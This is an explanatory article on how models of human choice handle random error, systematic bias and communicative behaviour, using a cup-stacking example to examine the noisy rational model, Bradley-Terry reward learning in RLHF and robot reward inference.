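# Systematic bias, noise and communication in models of human choice

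## What a model of human choice contains, and three ways a choice can fall short

A model of human choice is a rule that connects what a person wants with what that person does. Economists and psychologists build such models to explain behaviour, and robotics researchers build them because a machine that shares a road or a workbench with someone often has to move before it can see what the person will do. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes an autonomous car waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming driver whose light has just turned yellow. The driver may brake or speed up, and the car has to predict which before it turns.

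The simplest way to predict people's choices is to assume they always do what is best for them, and some robots have used this assumption. But people run out of time and misjudge trade-offs, so more recent models allow for mistakes. They usually allow only for random mistakes, which leaves out systematic errors in the same direction and choices that look like mistakes only because the person is trying to communicate something.

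### Actions, outcomes and rewards

An action is one of the options open to a person at a given moment, such as braking or accelerating. An outcome is something that may follow from it, such as clearing the junction or getting a fine. A reward is a number for how much the person wants an outcome. It need not be money. Most actions can lead to more than one outcome, so comparing them takes an average. The expected reward of an action is the average of its possible rewards, each weighted by its true probability. With K possible outcomes, probabilities p₁ to p_K and rewards R₁ to R_K:

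expected reward = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + p_K R_K

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, had participants work with a robot arm to stack five cups into a tower. A stable tower takes more effort to build, but it never falls and earns 20 points. An unstable tower is quicker to build, but it collapses four times in five. It earns 105 points if it stands and nothing if it collapses, so its expected reward is 0.2 × 105 + 0.8 × 0 = 21 points, compared with 20 for the stable tower. Someone who cares only about points therefore does best to build the unstable tower.

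A human policy model is a rule that gives the probability of each action a person might take, given the situation and what the person wants. For the cups, it gives two probabilities that add up to one. A model of a perfectly rational points-seeker assigns all the probability to the unstable tower. The noisy rational model, which is standard in robotics, assigns more than half to the unstable tower and the rest to the stable one.

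Any such rule comes from some procedure that turns wants into behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call this procedure the planner. They define a person as irrational if, for at least one thing she might want, her planner produces behaviour with a lower expected value than the best available. On this definition irrationality is a fault in planning, so wanting odd things is not irrational.

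### Prediction and reward inference

A human policy model can be run forwards, from wants to actions, to predict what a person will do next, as the waiting car must. It can also be run backwards to infer what a person wants from her choices, which is called reward inference. Machine-learning researchers know one branch of this work as inverse reinforcement learning, and they took it up largely because designers find it hard to write down by hand what a machine should aim for. The evidence can include actions that weren't meant to teach the machine anything. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) lists pushing a robot away and switching it off, along with demonstrations and comparisons between options.

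The backward use rests on Bayes' rule, which in one line is

P(reward | action) ∝ P(action | reward) × P(reward)

The middle term is the human policy model. The last term is how plausible each possible reward was before the person acted. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to one.

Suppose a robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses about a person stacking cups: she wants only points, or she also minds collapses a little. Its human policy model gives a probability of 0.27 that she builds the stable tower if she wants only points, and 0.45 if she also minds collapses (illustrative figures). If she then builds the stable tower, the equal starting probabilities cancel out, and the probability that she minds collapses rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.27 + 0.45), or about 63%.

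Only the comparison between 0.27 and 0.45 mattered there. Prediction needs each number to be right, while inference needs the numbers to differ in the right way between one possible reward and another. A model can therefore predict well and still infer badly. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved this in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* by constructing a set of nine observations and two models, where the model that gave the observed actions the higher probability gave the true wants the lower one.

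### Three people who take the sure 20

Ines, Maya and Ruth all know the payoffs, and all three build the stable tower.

Ines wants only points. She meant to go for the unstable tower, but she was in a hurry and picked up the wrong cup. She made a random error, meaning a departure from the best action that has no consistent direction and probably wouldn't happen again if she retried.

Maya wants points too, but a collapse bothers her about as much as losing one point would. This lowers the expected reward of the unstable tower to 0.2 × 105 − 0.8 × 1 = 20.2, which still beats 20, so she would build it if no one were watching. But the robot is watching, and it will stack cups on her behalf for the rest of the afternoon. If it sees her take the gamble, it may treat collapses as harmless. To prevent that, she takes the 20 instead, giving up 0.2 points of expected reward. This is a communicative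 choice, an action that departs from the directly best one to show an observer what the person wants. Milli and Dragan call a person who chooses this way pedagogic, and a person who simply goes for the best result literal.

Ruth knows that the unstable tower's expected reward is one point higher, but she takes the certain 20, and she chooses certainty over most other gambles too. She has a risk attitude, meaning a tendency to prefer or avoid uncertain outcomes more than their expected reward warrants. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* repeats economists' definition of a risk-averse person as someone who would rather have the expected value of a gamble for certain than take the gamble. Ruth goes further than this definition requires, since she gives up a point of expected reward for certainty. Her choice is a systematic bias, which is a departure from the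 best action that goes in the same direction each time the choice is repeated and does not serve to inform anyone. Kwon and colleagues use "cognitive bias" in much the same sense, for a systematic error in judgment, although it is debatable whether Ruth has made an error or simply likes certainty.

Three tests separate these people, at least on paper.

| Kind of departure | Does it average out over repetitions? | Does it vanish when nobody is watching? | Does it keep its direction? |
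|---|---|---|---|
| Random error (Ines) | Yes | No | No |
| Communicative choice (Maya) | Not while the observer has something to learn | Yes | Only towards whatever informs the observer |
| Systematic bias (Ruth) | No | No | Yes |

### Does it average out?

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, uses a shooting range to explain the difference between bias and scatter. One team's shots land close together but off the bull's-eye, which is bias. Another team's shots land all around it, which is scatter. An observer can guess where the biased team's next shot will land, but can't guess much about the scattered team's. The paper is mostly about scatter between people, such as judges who pass different sentences for the same crime, but the example applies equally well to one person who shoots many times.

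In the cup task, Ines's errors average out only if the payoffs vary, because a choice between two options has only one wrong answer. With the original payoffs, every slip leads her to build the stable tower. If the prize for the unstable tower drops from 105 points to 95, its expected reward drops to 19, so the stable tower becomes the better choice and a slip means building the unstable one. Over a mix of such tasks, Ines errs about as often towards risk as towards caution. Ruth builds the stable tower at both prizes, which is wrong only at 105, so all of her errors are cautious.

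People sometimes contradict themselves when they face the same choice again. In an experiment on health decisions in *Ambiguity preferences for health*, subjects repeated their original choice 76% of the time when they were close to indifferent, roughly as someone choosing between options worth 20 and 21 would be.

*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) measures how much of the apparent randomness in people's choices is repeatable. Participants chose between two slot machines after four plays in which the experimenters told them which machine to use. Every game appeared twice, several minutes apart, with identical opening plays and payouts, and the participants did not know this. If the situation alone determined the choice, nobody would switch between the two showings. If a fresh random draw determined it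 each time, people would switch at a rate of 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the machine with the lower average so far. For p = 0.2 that is 32%. Actual switching fell between the two predictions in every condition. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the apparent randomness was a repeatable response to what was on the screen, and that up to 86% was random. The random share could be lower because causes unrelated to the screen may account for part of the 86%.

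So some of what a modeller treats as random error comes from something missing from the model. A modeller can also make the opposite mistake and treat the effects of noise as bias. In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, Bhatia and Loomes (2017) consider a person whose taste for risk varies from moment to moment and who also makes slips in acting on it. Both disturbances are symmetric, yet together they can push her choices in one direction. In one calculation, a mildly risk-averse person choosing between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing takes the gamble 53% of the time. They also show that a risk-neutral person can appear risk-averse or risk-seeking. A small lean in the totals is therefore weak evidence of a bias unless the analysis allows for both kinds of noise.

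What the experimenter repeats also matters. *The neural correlates of risky decision making across short and long runs* (Rao, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) notes that people often choose differently when they will play a gamble many times rather than once, and that their long-run preferences are closer to expected value. Asking Ruth to commit to a hundred unstable towers at once might make her less cautious on that question only. A fair test asks her to make the single decision again on separate occasions.

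### Does it vanish when nobody is watching?

Once the robot leaves the room, Maya no longer has her reason for building the stable tower. This follows from a distinction in *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) between acting on the world and acting on somebody's beliefs. The paper's baseline is a person who plans as if no observer existed. A communicator has the same task but also plans around what an observer will conclude. Someone teaching a child to tie her shoes ties them slowly, exaggerates the loops and repeats the tricky part. The shoes still get tied, so one action can serve both purposes, and a communicative choice does not always require the person to give something up. In the experiments in *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), participants systematically acted differently when teaching a task than when just performing it.

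Communication is a poor explanation for a departure that survives in private, but it is only one possible explanation for a departure that disappears, because an audience also changes behaviour in other ways. *Intra-individual behavioural and neural signatures of audience effects and interactions* found that people made more predictable and more intense hand movements when a passive observer watched them, even though they did not intend to communicate anything. A stricter test would keep the robot in the room and let Maya see that it already avoids collapses. If she had been teaching the robot, she should then go back to the unstable tower because she has nothing left to teach, whereas someone who was only self-conscious would have no such reason to change.

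### Does it keep its direction?

We would expect Ruth to lean towards the safe option tomorrow, with other prizes, and with or without the robot. Most people's individual choices are far less consistent than Ruth's, though economists have generally assumed that risk preferences are fairly stable and carry over from one domain to another. Wong and Cheng (2013), in *Predictable or Not?*, asked people to make the same type of risky decision repeatedly. One decision explained less than 2% of the variation in another when the wording stressed gains, and less than 7% when it stressed losses. Researchers should therefore look for the direction of a bias across a long run of choices, or across many people who face the same choice.

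A harder problem with this test is that the target is hidden. Kahneman and colleagues ask the reader to imagine looking at the targets from behind, where the bull's-eye is out of sight. The scatter is just as visible from there, but the reader can't tell whether a tight cluster is on target. Someone trying to infer a person's reward is always in this position, because the bull's-eye is what the person wants. In the cup task, the points determine the best action only if Ruth cares about points alone. Repeating the task can show that she leans one way, but calling that lean a bias requires a further assumption about her reward.

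### One action, three readings

The robot cannot tell from a single stable tower which of the three women built it. It has to assume one kind of departure, and what it learns depends on that assumption. With the earlier figures, assuming random error raised the robot's confidence that the builder minds collapses from 50% to about 63%. If the robot instead assumes she is communicating, and would build the stable tower with probability 0.9 if she minded collapses and 0.1 if she did not, its confidence rises from 50% to 90%. If it assumes she avoids risk regardless, and would build the stable tower with probability 0.9 in either case, its confidence stays at 50%.

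Kahneman seems to disagree with part of this. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he says that a single decision can show bias, though not noise, and gives the example of an employer who turns down a woman because she is a woman. The example depends on knowing the employer's reason, and a robot that sees only which cup a hand reaches for cannot observe the reason for the choice.

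A person can be more than one of the three at once. Ruth can also be in a hurry and want the robot to learn something. Milli and Dragan studied people whom experimenters had asked to teach, and found that a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour fitted them much better than either model alone. Kwon and colleagues use a risk model that combines a bias and random error in one formula. Chan and colleagues point out that real people show a mix of irrationalities, some of which nobody has yet described, and that experimenters can't check an inference against a participant's true reward. They therefore studied simulated people, whose wants and errors they could set.

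## Random error, and why it cannot stand in for a bias

The robot's earlier probabilities for the stable tower, 0.27 and 0.45, come from the noisy rational model. For an action a, the model gives

P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(a′))

where R(a) is the expected reward of a, and the sum in the denominator runs over every available action a′. The rationality coefficient β is zero or more and sets how reliably the person picks the better action. The exponential turns each expected reward into a positive weight, and an action's probability is its share of the total weight. With only two actions, the probability of the better one is

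P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference between the two expected rewards.

For a builder who wants only points, the stable tower is worth 20 and the other tower 21. At β = 1 the weights are in the ratio 2.72 to 1, so she builds the stable tower with probability 1/3.72, or 0.27. At β = 3 she builds it only 5% of the time, and at β = 0 she picks at random. If she also minds collapses, the gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.2, and the probability of the stable tower at β = 1 rises to 0.45. The model fits the everyday observation that people make more mistakes when little depends on the choice.

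The formula uses β and the gap only as a product, so if we double every reward and halve β, all the predictions stay the same.

### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the best-known foundation in 1959. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) sets out his choice axiom along with more than a dozen other derivations. The axiom requires the odds between two options to stay the same regardless of which other options are available. Suppose a third tower worth 19 points joins the other two. At β = 1 the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the unstable tower remains 2.72 times as likely as the stable one. Luce showed that choices obey the axiom exactly when each option can be assigned a positive number so that people choose options in proportion to those numbers. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer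 and Mihm, 2024) notes that the rule is equivalent to the multinomial logit, which economists use widely.

Luce's axiom does not specify the numbers assigned to the options. Someone who builds three stable towers for every unstable one satisfies it with the numbers 3 and 1. The noisy rational model adds the assumption that each number equals exp(β × expected reward), which ties the choice to what the person wants. This assumption causes the trouble with biases.

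A second derivation explains why modellers treat the formula as a model of random error. In this version, a person adds a random disturbance to the reward of each option and takes the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the formula gives the exact choice probabilities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this version and credits it to Luce and to the economist Daniel McFadden. Every option gets the same kind of disturbance, so the noise favours none of them. Psychologists had earlier used disturbances that follow an ordinary bell curve, and Hamilton and his co-authors report that the two versions usually fit data almost equally well.

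Statisticians call the two-option form the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It now has a large role in training language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, scores each response, and training adjusts the scores until the Bradley-Terry formula makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes these steps in detail.

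### The one-half bound

Suppose a person must choose between two actions, one worse than the other. The noisy rational model never predicts that she will take the worse one more than half the time. The argument has three premises:

1. The reward is fixed in advance. In the tower task it is the number of points.
2. For every positive β, the action with the higher expected reward gets the higher probability. At β = 0 the two probabilities are equal.
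3. β is never negative.

The two probabilities add up to one, and by the second and third premises the worse action never has the larger one, so its probability is at most one half.

The second premise does not depend on the exponential. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a general form in which the probability of choosing an option is an increasing function F of its advantage, with F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so swapping the two options swaps their probabilities. Setting t = 0 gives F(0) = 1/2, so an option with a negative advantage is chosen less than half the time. The bound therefore holds for normally distributed noise and any other symmetric noise that enters at the moment of comparison. Adding options does not weaken it, because a worse action can never be more probable than the best one.

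Dropping the third premise would allow a fit, but its predictions would be absurd. With β = −1.1, the formula predicts that a points-seeker builds the stable tower 75% of the time, prefers 20 points to a certain 100, and chooses the worse option more reliably as the stakes rise. People don't behave this way. When Kwon and colleagues gave drivers choices with expected rewards far apart, 93% of the choices were optimal.

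Even if β varies between people, or within one person over the course of a day, the model cannot predict that people will choose the worse of two actions more than half the time. Each person's β is zero or more at every moment, so the probability that they choose the worse action is at most one half, and the average of such probabilities is also at most one half.

The bound allows for noise that enters earlier, such as the shifting taste for risk that Bhatia and Loomes studied, or errors in perceiving the payoffs. A modeller who wants to include such noise has to specify where it enters, which the noisy rational model does not do.

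### When three people in four take the sure 20

In the laboratory version of the tower task, Kwon and colleagues found that the ten participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. If that figure covers the two trials recorded for each participant, it amounts to 15 out of 20. Tossing a fair coin 20 times would give at least 15 heads about one time in fifty. The calculation that follows assumes that 75% is the true rate.

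The standard way to fit β is to choose the value that makes the observed choices most probable. The observed share of stable towers is 0.75, but the model can only predict shares from 0 to 0.5. The data become more probable as the prediction gets closer to 0.75, so the best fit is β = 0, where the prediction reaches its maximum of 0.5. Kwon and colleagues conclude more generally that the noisy rational model comes closest to people who choose suboptimally when it gives every action the same probability.

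Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much the fit still misses. For each action, take the logarithm of its real share divided by its predicted share, then average these logarithms using the real shares as weights. The result is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is called the nat. For the towers at β = 0,

0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats

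Any positive β does worse.

| β | Predicted share of stable towers | Divergence from the real 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.131 nats |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.287 nats |
| 1 | 27% | 0.501 nats |
| 3 | 5% | 1.736 nats |

More data would not close the remaining gap of 0.131 nats, because it comes from the form of the model. Extra observations reduce the sampling error in an estimate of β, but here the best possible β is already known to be zero. The gap has little effect on the probability of one choice, but the effect accumulates over a long record. If someone builds 30 stable towers in 40 attempts, a model that predicts 75% gives that record about 190 times the probability that the 50/50 model gives it. For 75 stable towers in 100 attempts, the factor is about 480,000.

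The fitted prediction is also hard to interpret. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that under a formula of this kind, a 50/50 split may mean that the options are nearly equal in value or that people fail to notice the difference. A gap of zero with any β gives the same prediction as any gap with β = 0. Neither explanation fits Ruth, who notices the difference and still prefers certainty.

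In practice a modeller would fit β to several tasks at once, and the resulting value fits none of them well. Suppose a person builds the stable tower 75% of the time and chooses a certain 25 points over a certain 20 in 93% of cases (illustrative figures). With equal amounts of data from both tasks, the best single β is about 0.37. The model then predicts that she builds the stable tower only 41% of the time, which gets her preference between the towers the wrong way round. It also predicts 86% correct choices in the easy task, which overstates how often she errs.

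### What if the reward is not fixed?

The first of the three premises is the weakest. The experimenters awarded points, but people need not value 105 points 5.25 times as much as 20. Suppose a prize's value is the square root of its points. The stable tower is then worth √20 = 4.47 and the unstable one 0.2 × √105 = 2.05, so the stable tower is the better action. With β = 0.45, the ordinary noisy rational formula predicts that people build it 75% of the time, and the divergence falls from 0.131 nats to zero.

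The expected points differ by only 1 in 20, so even a slight dislike of large spreads reverses the order. If value equals points raised to some power, the stable tower comes out ahead for any power below about 0.97. Kwon and colleagues attribute the model's failure to its use of untransformed probabilities, but for this one task, transforming the rewards alone is enough to reverse the order. Their own risk model transforms both rewards and probabilities, then puts the result into the same exponential formula. The two models they compare therefore share the same random error and differ in the formula's inputs.

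The one-half bound therefore depends on the reward scale as well as the formula. A critic could fairly say that the participants made no mistake and that the modeller used the wrong scale. But if the modeller is free to choose any scale, it is too easy to fit the data. A power of 0.95 with β = 1.9 also gives exactly 75% for the towers, and so do countless other pairs of values. To choose between them, the modeller needs a second task. If the prize for the unstable tower rises to 200 points, the square-root scale still predicts 68% stable towers, while the power of 0.95 predicts almost none. A scale that fits the first task but not the second is wrong, and if no scale fits every task, the modeller has to look for an explanation other than the value of points.

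When the aim is to learn the reward, it is not held fixed, so the misfit disappears. A reward model trained on choices in which three people in four pick the stable tower will score that tower higher by ln 3 / β and reproduce the 75% perfectly. The inferred reward then contains the bias, and the good fit gives no sign of it. Recruiting more annotators helps only if their biases differ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a bias annotators share, for instance from working under the same conditions, can survive averaging and end up in the learned reward, although the paper's numbers are illustrative and still need empirical testing.

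### Fitting β to the person

Many systems set β to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, propose measuring it instead. They give a person a known reward to pursue, record what she does, and choose the β that makes her behaviour most probable. They do this separately for each type of feedback, because someone may be good at saying which of two routes is better but poor at steering along one herself. The learner then uses the fitted β to infer rewards it does not know.

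β probably varies from person to person. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgments in which 25 participants chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so each true gap was known. The slope corresponding to β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants.

Ghosal and colleagues tested their method on simulated people in a grid of coloured tiles, with a different reward for each colour. They scored each inferred reward by regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that is lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. For simulated people who were noisy rational, fitting β did about as well as using its true value.

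The harder test used simulated people with systematic biases, none of whom matched the noisy rational model at any positive β. Some gave too little weight to later rewards, and others attended mainly to the most intense moments of a route. For both groups, fitting β generally led to lower regret than using the default of 1. With the two biases combined at moderate strength, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.1, so the last two are hard to tell apart. In the single-bias tests, however, the fitted model often had much higher regret than the learner that knew the exact bias.

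Fitting β brought no improvement for a third group of simulated people, optimists and pessimists who planned as if good outcomes were more or less likely than they really were. At the strongest settings, the noisy rational model matched their behaviour poorly under every reward the researchers tried. This bias is the closest of the three to the tower problem, since it also concerns how people treat uncertain outcomes.

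The learner could fail to recover the reward even when the noisy rational model closely imitated the behaviour. This happened under severe short-sightedness, because many different rewards explained the behaviour about equally well.

A model with no place for bias can still help with biased people if it uses a low β, and the paper's mathematics shows why. When a person's choice is worse than the best one by an amount d, the model assigns it a probability of at most exp(−βd) under her true reward. With a high β, the learner therefore treats one poor choice as strong evidence against her true reward. Lowering β makes the learner less confident in every choice it sees, including the mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring towards a low β when no accurate estimate is available.

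They also ran a study with seven human participants, who steered a marker across the grid under time pressure with slippery controls, and separately compared pairs of finished routes. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the steering (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for the comparisons (p = 0.34), where the participants were already close to optimal. The gain was largest when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request. However, slippery controls at six steps per second probably cause a good deal of random error, which β was designed to describe, so the study offers little evidence about people whose errors are systematically biased.

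The tower example shows what fitting β does when a person's choices are systematically biased. If β is fitted to the tower task alone, it is zero, and the robot learns nothing from any of her choices. If β is fitted to the two tasks above, it is 0.37, and the robot draws the wrong conclusion more slowly than it would with β = 1. Suppose she cares only about points, and the robot watches her build 20 towers, 15 of them stable. The probability it assigns to her minding when towers collapse rises from 50% to 99.8% with β = 1, and to 86% with β = 0.37.

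### Lowering β one comparison at a time

A single β for each person treats all her choices as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead set β separately for each comparison in a language model's training data. A second language model acts as a judge. It reads the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

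β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β drops around it. In the larger of their two experiments t was 0.40 and k was 30, which works almost like a switch. A choice with a 20% estimated chance of bias gets a β of 0.998, and one with a 60% chance gets 0.002.

The larger experiment used about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a pair of answers, one correct and one typical of the bias. They generated the preference labels themselves, without human annotators, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and tested that model on held-out questions.

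The language model trained with adjusted β chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. Accuracy fell to about 1.8% when β was fixed, whether at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Assigning β at random did not help either.

This pattern arises because each label raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other, by an amount proportional to β when the two scores are equal. If all four labels on a question have the same β, the three labels for the biased answer outweigh the one for the other answer at any value of β. The biased answer therefore ends up with the higher score, and a smaller β only makes the difference in scores larger. A language model trained to produce high-scoring answers then gives the biased answer almost always, whereas the simulated annotators chose the other answer a quarter of the time.

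Unequal values of β can change the outcome. With three biased labels and one correct label, the correct answer scores higher if the β of each biased label is less than a third of the β of the correct one. Another test, on the smaller collection of 205 questions, supports this account. When the researchers lowered β according to how likely a question was to provoke bias, whichever answer the annotator had chosen, accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as the 9.9% with a fixed β. That version reduces the weight of both sides equally and leaves the three-to-one majority intact. When β depended on the chosen answer, accuracy rose to 54.6%.

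Still, all the work of pointing towards the right answer falls to the remaining correct labels. Lowering β weakens the push from a biased label, and at β = 0 the push is gone. No permitted value turns it into a push the other way. In the larger experiment, accuracy fell as biased labels became more common:

| Biased labels for each correct one | Fixed β | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
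| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Horter and colleagues did not test a case in which every annotator has the bias. The argument above implies that the method would then have nothing to amplify and could at best ignore the data. Similarly, a judge that correctly flagged every one of Ruth's stable towers would leave the robot with no information about what she wants.

The method also depends heavily on the judge, which decides whose labels count. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved on the fixed-β version by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point. The judge also needed some correction. For each bias, the researchers used 20 examples with known answers to check whether its scores were reversed, and they tuned t and k on a further set of such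 examples. Real annotation projects seldom have known answers, particularly on questions of taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, and defend it by saying that they intervene only where psychologists have long documented poor choices.

The experiment shows that, in simulated conditions that suit the method, a judge who knows a bias reasonably well can recover the good labels even when most labels are bad. It is still unknown whether the method would work for annotators whose errors are less regular.

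Xing's analysis makes the limit precise. Suppose each comparison has its own β of zero or more, which is as much freedom as the formula permits. For a given reward, these values can then reproduce any set of choice shares in which the majority favours the better option, and none in which a majority favours the worse one. Reversing a majority takes a separate term added to the gap:

log-odds of the stable tower = η + β × (reward of stable − reward of unstable)

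The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of building the stable tower and the probability of not building it. The term η is a constant lean towards one option that does not depend on the gap, so random error and a consistent direction now have separate parameters. With β = 1 and η = 2.1, and the reward still measured in points, the formula gives 75% stable towers. If the prize drops to 95, the stable tower is worth 1 point more than the unstable one and the formula gives 96%. If the prize rises to 200, the gap of 20 points outweighs the lean and almost everyone gambles.

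Such biases appear in real data. In the experiment with tilted bars, for the same true gap, each extra second participants spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it. This was about as large as the increase for a full step in match quality. However, people may also look longer at what they are already about to choose.

Xing also proves that if the added term η can take any value for each pair of options, then any reward can explain any set of comparisons, because η can be chosen to offset any mismatch between them. A model that can express a bias therefore needs some restriction on the form the bias takes. Economists and psychologists have spent decades working out what that restriction should be for choices under risk.

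## Choices made to inform an observer

A person may consistently favor certain options on purpose because someone is watching, rather than because of a bias. A person who makes a communicative choice, as Maya did, considers what an observer will conclude from it, while a literal person chooses as if she were alone.

### Why a person gains from being understood

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it is at the start, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. The robot's goal is to serve her wants without adopting them as its own. If she makes coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

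The person teaches the robot what she wants because it will then get more reward for her later. Neither player is rewarded for teaching or learning itself.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values a paperclip at w and a staple at 1 − w. She goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose w = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts literally, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to her, because one of each is worth only 1.00. A robot that expects literal behaviour then learns only that w is below one half. If all such values are equally likely, it acts on their average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which she values at 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Compared with acting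 literally, she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Making one of each brings her 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples brings 92 × (1 − w). One of each is therefore better than two staples when w is above 41/92, or about 0.45, and by symmetry it is better than two paperclips when w is below 51/92, or about 0.55. A literal person would make one of each only if w were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that literal behaviour is not always the best response to a robot that expects it.

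In another simulation, a person steered a robot around a grid and then left it to act alone. A literal demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while an instructive one visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot did significantly better after instructive demonstrations. It learned best when it expected a moderate amount of error. When it assumed a β near zero, it learned nothing from the person's route. When it assumed a very high β, it expected the same route under many different rewards, so she could not signal which one was hers.

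The ideal solution to the game requires both players to agree in advance on how to signal, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is infeasible in practice. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to compute solutions, which also lets the modeller drop the assumption that the person is rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the person taught the robot, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she benefited. Outside a simulation, the robot has to guess whether she is teaching.

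### Grass or pavement

Milli and Dragan show why that guess matters. A robot watches a person walk to a goal by one of two equally good routes, over grass or over pavement. The robot knows that pavement is always allowed and has to work out whether grass is too. Suppose it initially assigns a 50% probability to grass being allowed.

If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time. If grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. When a robot that expects literal behaviour sees her on the pavement, Bayes' rule gives

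P(allowed | pavement) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

A person who is teaching would always walk on the grass if it were allowed, because doing so shows that it is allowed. A robot that expects teaching therefore gives "allowed" a probability of 0 when it sees her on the pavement. If she is being literal and grass is allowed, she takes the pavement on half of her walks, and the robot wrongly becomes certain that grass is not allowed. Later evidence can't correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities and a zero stays zero. If she crosses the lawn the next day, the robot has already ruled out the only hypothesis that could explain it.

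The opposite mistake is milder. Suppose she is teaching and the robot takes her literally. Her walk on the pavement means that grass is certainly forbidden, but the robot still gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3. It favors the right answer with too little confidence.

### The price of a lesson

Real people do not switch so cleanly between the two styles. Milli and Dragan model a communicative person by adding a term to her reward R:

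R′ = R + κ × (belief in the truth after the action − belief in the truth before it)

Belief in the truth is the probability that a robot expecting literal behaviour assigns to her actual reward. The number κ, which is zero or more, sets how many points a correct belief is worth to her. R′ replaces R in the noisy rational formula, and on a route with several steps she also takes later values of R′ into account.

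Suppose grass is allowed. Walking on the grass raises the robot's belief that it is allowed from 1/2 to 1, and taking the pavement lowers that belief to 1/3, so the grass has an advantage of κ × 2/3 over the pavement. With β = 1, she takes the grass 50% of the time at κ = 0, 88% at κ = 3 and 98% at κ = 6. If the grass is wet and she loses 1 point by crossing it, she still takes it 73% of the time at κ = 3.

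The same calculation applies to Maya, who gave up 0.2 points to build a stable tower. With the earlier figures for β = 1, the robot's belief that she dislikes collapses would be 63% after a stable tower and 43% after an unstable one. Informing the robot is therefore worth about 0.2 × κ points, which exceeds the 0.2 points she gave up if κ is above about 1.

In the office game, the value of a correct belief comes from the items the robot will make later. In Milli and Dragan's formula, κ is a free parameter the modeller must choose or fit. A κ fitted to a person who will use the robot for an afternoon may therefore be wrong for someone who will keep it for years.

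### What people do when they teach

In *Showing versus doing*, Ho and colleagues ran two online experiments, each with 60 participants. In the first, participants crossed a small grid to reach one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, and others had to show a partner where it was. Although arriving at a goal already reveals it, participants who were showing a partner chose routes that ruled out the other goals more often than those who were not (1.82 times per goal against 1.05). They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, a difference the researchers' model had not predicted.

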